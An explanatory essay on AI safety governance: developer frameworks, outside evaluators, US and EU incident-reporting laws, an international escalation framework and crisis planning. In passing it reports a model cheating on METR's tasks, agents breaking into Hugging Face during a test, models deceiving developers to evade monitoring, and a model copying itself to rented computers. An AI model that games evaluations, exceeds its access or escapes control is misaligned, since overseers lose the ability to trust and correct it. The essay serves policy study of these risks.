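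An employee who thinks that managers have wrongly dismissed an alert needs a way to raise the concern without going through them. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which SaferAI scored, let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and allowed complaints about that officer to go to the board. This would help if managers had skipped a required test, but less if they had followed every step and read the evidence too generously, because that might not breach the policy.

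Overall, Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent. The gap between such a company and the median was widest in governance, at 75 percent against 20. Companies can appoint a risk officer or commission an audit without advances in the science of testing, so the immaturity of the field is a poor excuse for this gap.

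However, the scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. SaferAI also chose a demanding standard, drawn largely from industries with decades of practice. It had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

### Evaluators from outside

An outside evaluator has no product to release, but depends on the developer for access to the model. The developer can decide which version outsiders test, how long they have and whether they see the model's reasoning. Evaluators who report unwelcome findings may worry that they won't be invited back.

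Developers can also control what outside evaluators publish. All twelve frameworks scored zero on a commitment to let these evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so an evaluator could confirm an alert and still be unable to tell anyone. Outside audits can also be narrow. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer would check that the company had held its meetings and written its reports, but not that it had reached the right conclusion.

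In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that third-party evaluators be embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to having them whether or not other developers did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could see a model before the company had decided how to describe it, and could notice tests that the company had run but not reported. However, working among the developer's staff for months can also make an evaluator more sympathetic to them. Bank and nuclear regulators that station inspectors on site face the same problem.

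By December, there was little public evidence of what the pledges had produced. METR's eleven-week examination of Anthropic's internal data shows what deep access can achieve. But METR finished in November, so it must have begun by mid-September, and the work may not have resulted from the pledge. Anthropic's cuts to the public report also show the limits of access without control over publication. To act as a check on dismissed alerts, embedded evaluators would need the right to publish their conclusion, or at least to take it to a board or a government.

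### What the law requires developers to report

Governments learn about AI dangers mainly through incident-reporting rules. An incident is a real-world event, such as a theft of model weights or an attack carried out with a model's help. A capability finding is a test result about what a model could do. The laws set short deadlines for reporting incidents, but mostly leave capability findings to periodic documents.

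| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to comply | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incidents | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, other limits for other harms | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
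| Duties about capabilities | A framework with risk tiers and estimates of when models will pass them | A published framework, a summary of results at release, and regular confidential summaries about internal use | A published framework that goes into detail, and confidential summaries about internal use |

The European deadlines come from the Code of Practice, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Developers who do not sign the Code must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The Code also requires something close to an alert threshold. At least one risk tier must lie beyond the abilities of current models, and developers must estimate when they will pass the highest tier so that authorities can prepare.

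California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
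- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can be met before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. If a model helps testers plan a biological attack, the result is a capability finding rather than an incident, so the 15-day deadline does not apply.

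When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. For models used inside the company, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to the portal for these summaries, which also takes incident reports from developers and the public. A company that made an alarming discovery the day after sending its summary could wait almost three months to report it. If the danger would arise only when outsiders used the model, the discovery might not belong in the summary, and the state might first learn of it on the day of release.

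OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Nobody was reported injured, so under California's definition the duty to report the incident would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls. A rule covering any unauthorised attack by a model on outside systems would have made the duty clear immediately.

New York gives developers less time to report than California does, and the period can start sooner. The text published by the New York State Senate gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, and New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement by the bill's sponsor, explains that a reasonable belief is enough to start the 72 hours. Suppose a company reasonably believes on 1 March that a reportable incident has happened, and confirms it on 20 March. In New York, the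 report would be due on 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, so the report would be due on 4 April. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that New York, like California, has a 24-hour limit for imminent danger.

The governor signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version brought many of the state's rules closer to California's but kept New York's faster deadline. Both states let developers set their own capability thresholds, though New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they set and assess those thresholds (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*).

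A developer that breaks its own framework can then be fined. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. In New York, fines for failures such as not reporting an incident can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. These sums are small for the largest developers. The fines may also reward vague drafting, because "we may consider pausing" would be hard to break, whereas a breach of "we will pause at a score of 50" can be proved. New York's demand for detail works against this, but a company can describe a procedure in detail without committing to act.

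California limits what a developer may say about an alert by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that raised its published threshold after a model had crossed it would therefore have to justify the change publicly, though only after making it.

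The Office of Emergency Services must review each report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The reporting rules do not require anyone to take action on the model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. Officials have their own conflicts of interest, though they do not share the developer's commercial interest. A state may not want to drive away a large employer, and a government that buys a company's models may hesitate to call them dangerous.

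### When an incident needs an international response

An AI incident in one country can require action in several. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out a framework for deciding when it does, and checked it against the regulations in force in April 2026. It applies eight criteria in order:

1. **Cause.** Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for instance for military use?
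3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model assist with a CBRN weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. **Harm.** Is the harm of a recognised kind, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Does containing it take international coordination?
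7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Assessors *escalate* an incident if it meets the third criterion or if severe harm is spreading across borders. Escalation means that countries need to coordinate. Assessors issue an *alert* for near misses and for less severe incidents that matter to other countries. An alert here means only sharing information or offering help. Assessors *discard* the rest.

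When Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents, it classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". It worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude.

More troubling, the framework discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Help with a chemical or biological weapon is supposed to trigger immediate escalation, but that is the third criterion, and the first concerns cause. Any framework that applies its criteria in sequence has this weakness, because a case that fails the first is never assessed against the rest. The framework does let assessors record how confident they are about the cause. It could also let them apply the third criterion to a suspected weapons case while investigators look for proof.

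In Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter account for the forum LessWrong, the framework's authors identify three designs for escalation rules that lead to missed incidents:

- **The rule waits for confirmed harm.** A developer may see that someone has stolen its model's weights, but the resulting attack will happen on systems it cannot observe. By the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to contain.
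- **The rule looks at one incident at a time.** In early 2026, users of xAI's Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image might count as moderate harm, so no single one would trigger a response.
- **The rule depends on a legal concept that nobody can test quickly.** The EU's definition of a serious incident includes infringing obligations that protect fundamental rights. An engineer dealing with an incident at night cannot establish that from a server log.

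The full paper adds a fourth design, in which rules depend on a distinct event even though the harm is continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Depending on whether a rule counts this as an incident, it will be triggered either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain level of fraud and escalate when losses rise abnormally above it.

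The EU's rules for financial firms also show how to make a threshold testable without setting it at the level of a catastrophe. Their tests for a major computer failure include whether it affects more than 10 percent of users, lasts over 24 hours or costs more than €100,000, all of which staff can check within a day.

The evidence for the framework is modest, because ten incidents are too few to estimate how often it would go wrong and its designers also applied it themselves. Their account of the severity scale is hard to reconcile with their results. They escalated the Grok images and the psychological harm to chatbot users because they judged the combined harm severe, but they report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's written descriptions. They seem to have used their own judgement where the written scale was inadequate. Their conclusion may be right,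 but another team following the same text could have discarded both cases.

### What carries over to test results

The framework is for incidents. Gomez and colleagues say that the question of escalation arises when a danger appears in actual use, even if earlier tests had revealed it. Several of the criteria would make no sense for a capability evaluation. There is no need to ask whether AI was the cause, since the model is what is being tested, and there is no harm to grade or damage to reverse. A company that applied the whole sequence to a test result would stop at the question of harm and probably discard the result.

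The criterion for immediate escalation transfers best, because it covers a few findings that are serious whatever has happened so far. A developer could draw up a similar list for tests, which might include a model completing a realistic attack from end to end or escaping from its test environment. The pattern criterion is also useful. Three developers might each find a small, unexplained gain on the same laboratory task, and each might reasonably think it too minor to report. Only someone who saw all three results could recognise the trend, and at present no one is sure to see them all.

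A model that fails at the last step of a dangerous task is the direct equivalent of a near miss. Watching for abnormal change, as banks do, would also have helped with Google's cyber alert threshold, which four models in a row had met. Once an alert is permanently on, staff can use a second trigger based on the rate of improvement to decide when to look again.

Gomez and colleagues also describe an information problem that applies even more strongly to tests than to incidents. The developer sees the early signs of danger but has the least reason to report them and cannot judge the harm outside the company, while the people who could judge that harm never see the signs. Journalists and intelligence agencies sometimes uncover incidents themselves, as they did with Russian influence campaigns that left no trace in developers' own systems, but nobody outside a company will happen to find an unpublished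 test result. The case for a legal duty to report capability findings quickly is therefore at least as strong as the case for reporting incidents, yet the laws set short deadlines only for incidents.

### Fixed triggers or expert judgement

Everyone along the escalation path has to decide when to follow a rule and when to use judgement. The argument for fixed triggers starts from the fact that people who choose a standard after seeing the result know how each choice will affect them, as a developer with a release date plainly does.

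The argument also depends on people in this position leaning towards the interpretation that requires less action. The evidence for this is mixed. Analysts classifying hunger placed too many areas just below the crisis threshold, where donors had less to pay. But OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted burdensome safeguards for models they had not shown to be dangerous. Those companies had prepared the safeguards beforehand, which made caution easier, so we can't infer from these cases what they would have done if caution had meant a long delay.

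A rule written in advance should keep people from biasing the decision in either direction, but only if they cannot easily rewrite it. SaferAI reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. This does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of the scores, but a threshold gives outsiders little protection if the company can delete it a month later.

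The last part of the argument is that engineers, customers and governments can prepare for a response if they know what will trigger it. This is sound whatever anyone's motives are, but it requires the company to specify the response as well as the trigger. OpenAI had not done this for Critical cyber capabilities when the need arose.

The argument for using judgement starts from the fact that test scores measure danger only indirectly and can be misleading. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, METR estimated its time horizon at either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. A fixed trigger would have given a definite answer with either estimate, but nobody would have had reason to trust it.

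Supporters of judgement add that nobody can list in advance every way a test may fail or a danger may appear, which also seems right. Somalia's drought plan had no entry for locusts, and a list of dangerous capabilities written in 2023 would have left out some that matter in 2026.

Someone must therefore be able to overrule a trigger. That person need not be the executive who wants to release the model, because having a stake in the result does not make anyone better at spotting a broken test. Broken tests can also miss dangerous capabilities, so if experts may cancel an alert because a model had seen the answers, they should also be able to raise one because poor elicitation had kept its score low.

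The two arguments are therefore compatible if the rule and the experts have different jobs. The rule can set the default response and how long reviewers have to object. Reviewers without a stake in the release can cancel an alert if they give written reasons, and any evaluator can raise an alert that the rule did not trigger. The main drawback is that independent reviewers may know less about the model than the people who built it, and will need time to catch up. Holding the release during the review makes this delay less dangerous, but it also gives the company a reason to press the reviewers for a quick answer.

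### Planning for many possible crises

Governments might also rely less on thresholds. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block action altogether, as it has in climate negotiations. Developers' thresholds differ a good deal, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Mengesha and colleagues accept that if-then commitments help, because they settle who will act without anyone having to predict when. But they worry that the state may have nothing ready when the trigger is met.

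Mengesha and colleagues propose planning for many different crises at once, because preparing for the most likely one is not enough. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain had not planned for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. The proposal covers four kinds of crisis (loss of control, biological attack, cyberattack and concentration of power) and varies each by three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations per kind. For every scenario, Mengesha and colleagues ask which government capabilities would help, whether officials could use them in time, and whether anything else could replace them.

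One scenario might be an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. Officials can work out today who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would need to get the computers shut down, even if they disagree about how likely the scenario is.

In a pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might choose. Mobilising institutions ranked much lower when the researchers counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities they examined were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail.

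These results are illustrative. The researchers identified 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each once or twice, and they did the rating themselves. The method also does not define when a crisis has begun. A government prepared to shut down rented computers still needs someone to tell it that a model is running on them, and must decide how much evidence to require before cutting off other customers who use the same machines.
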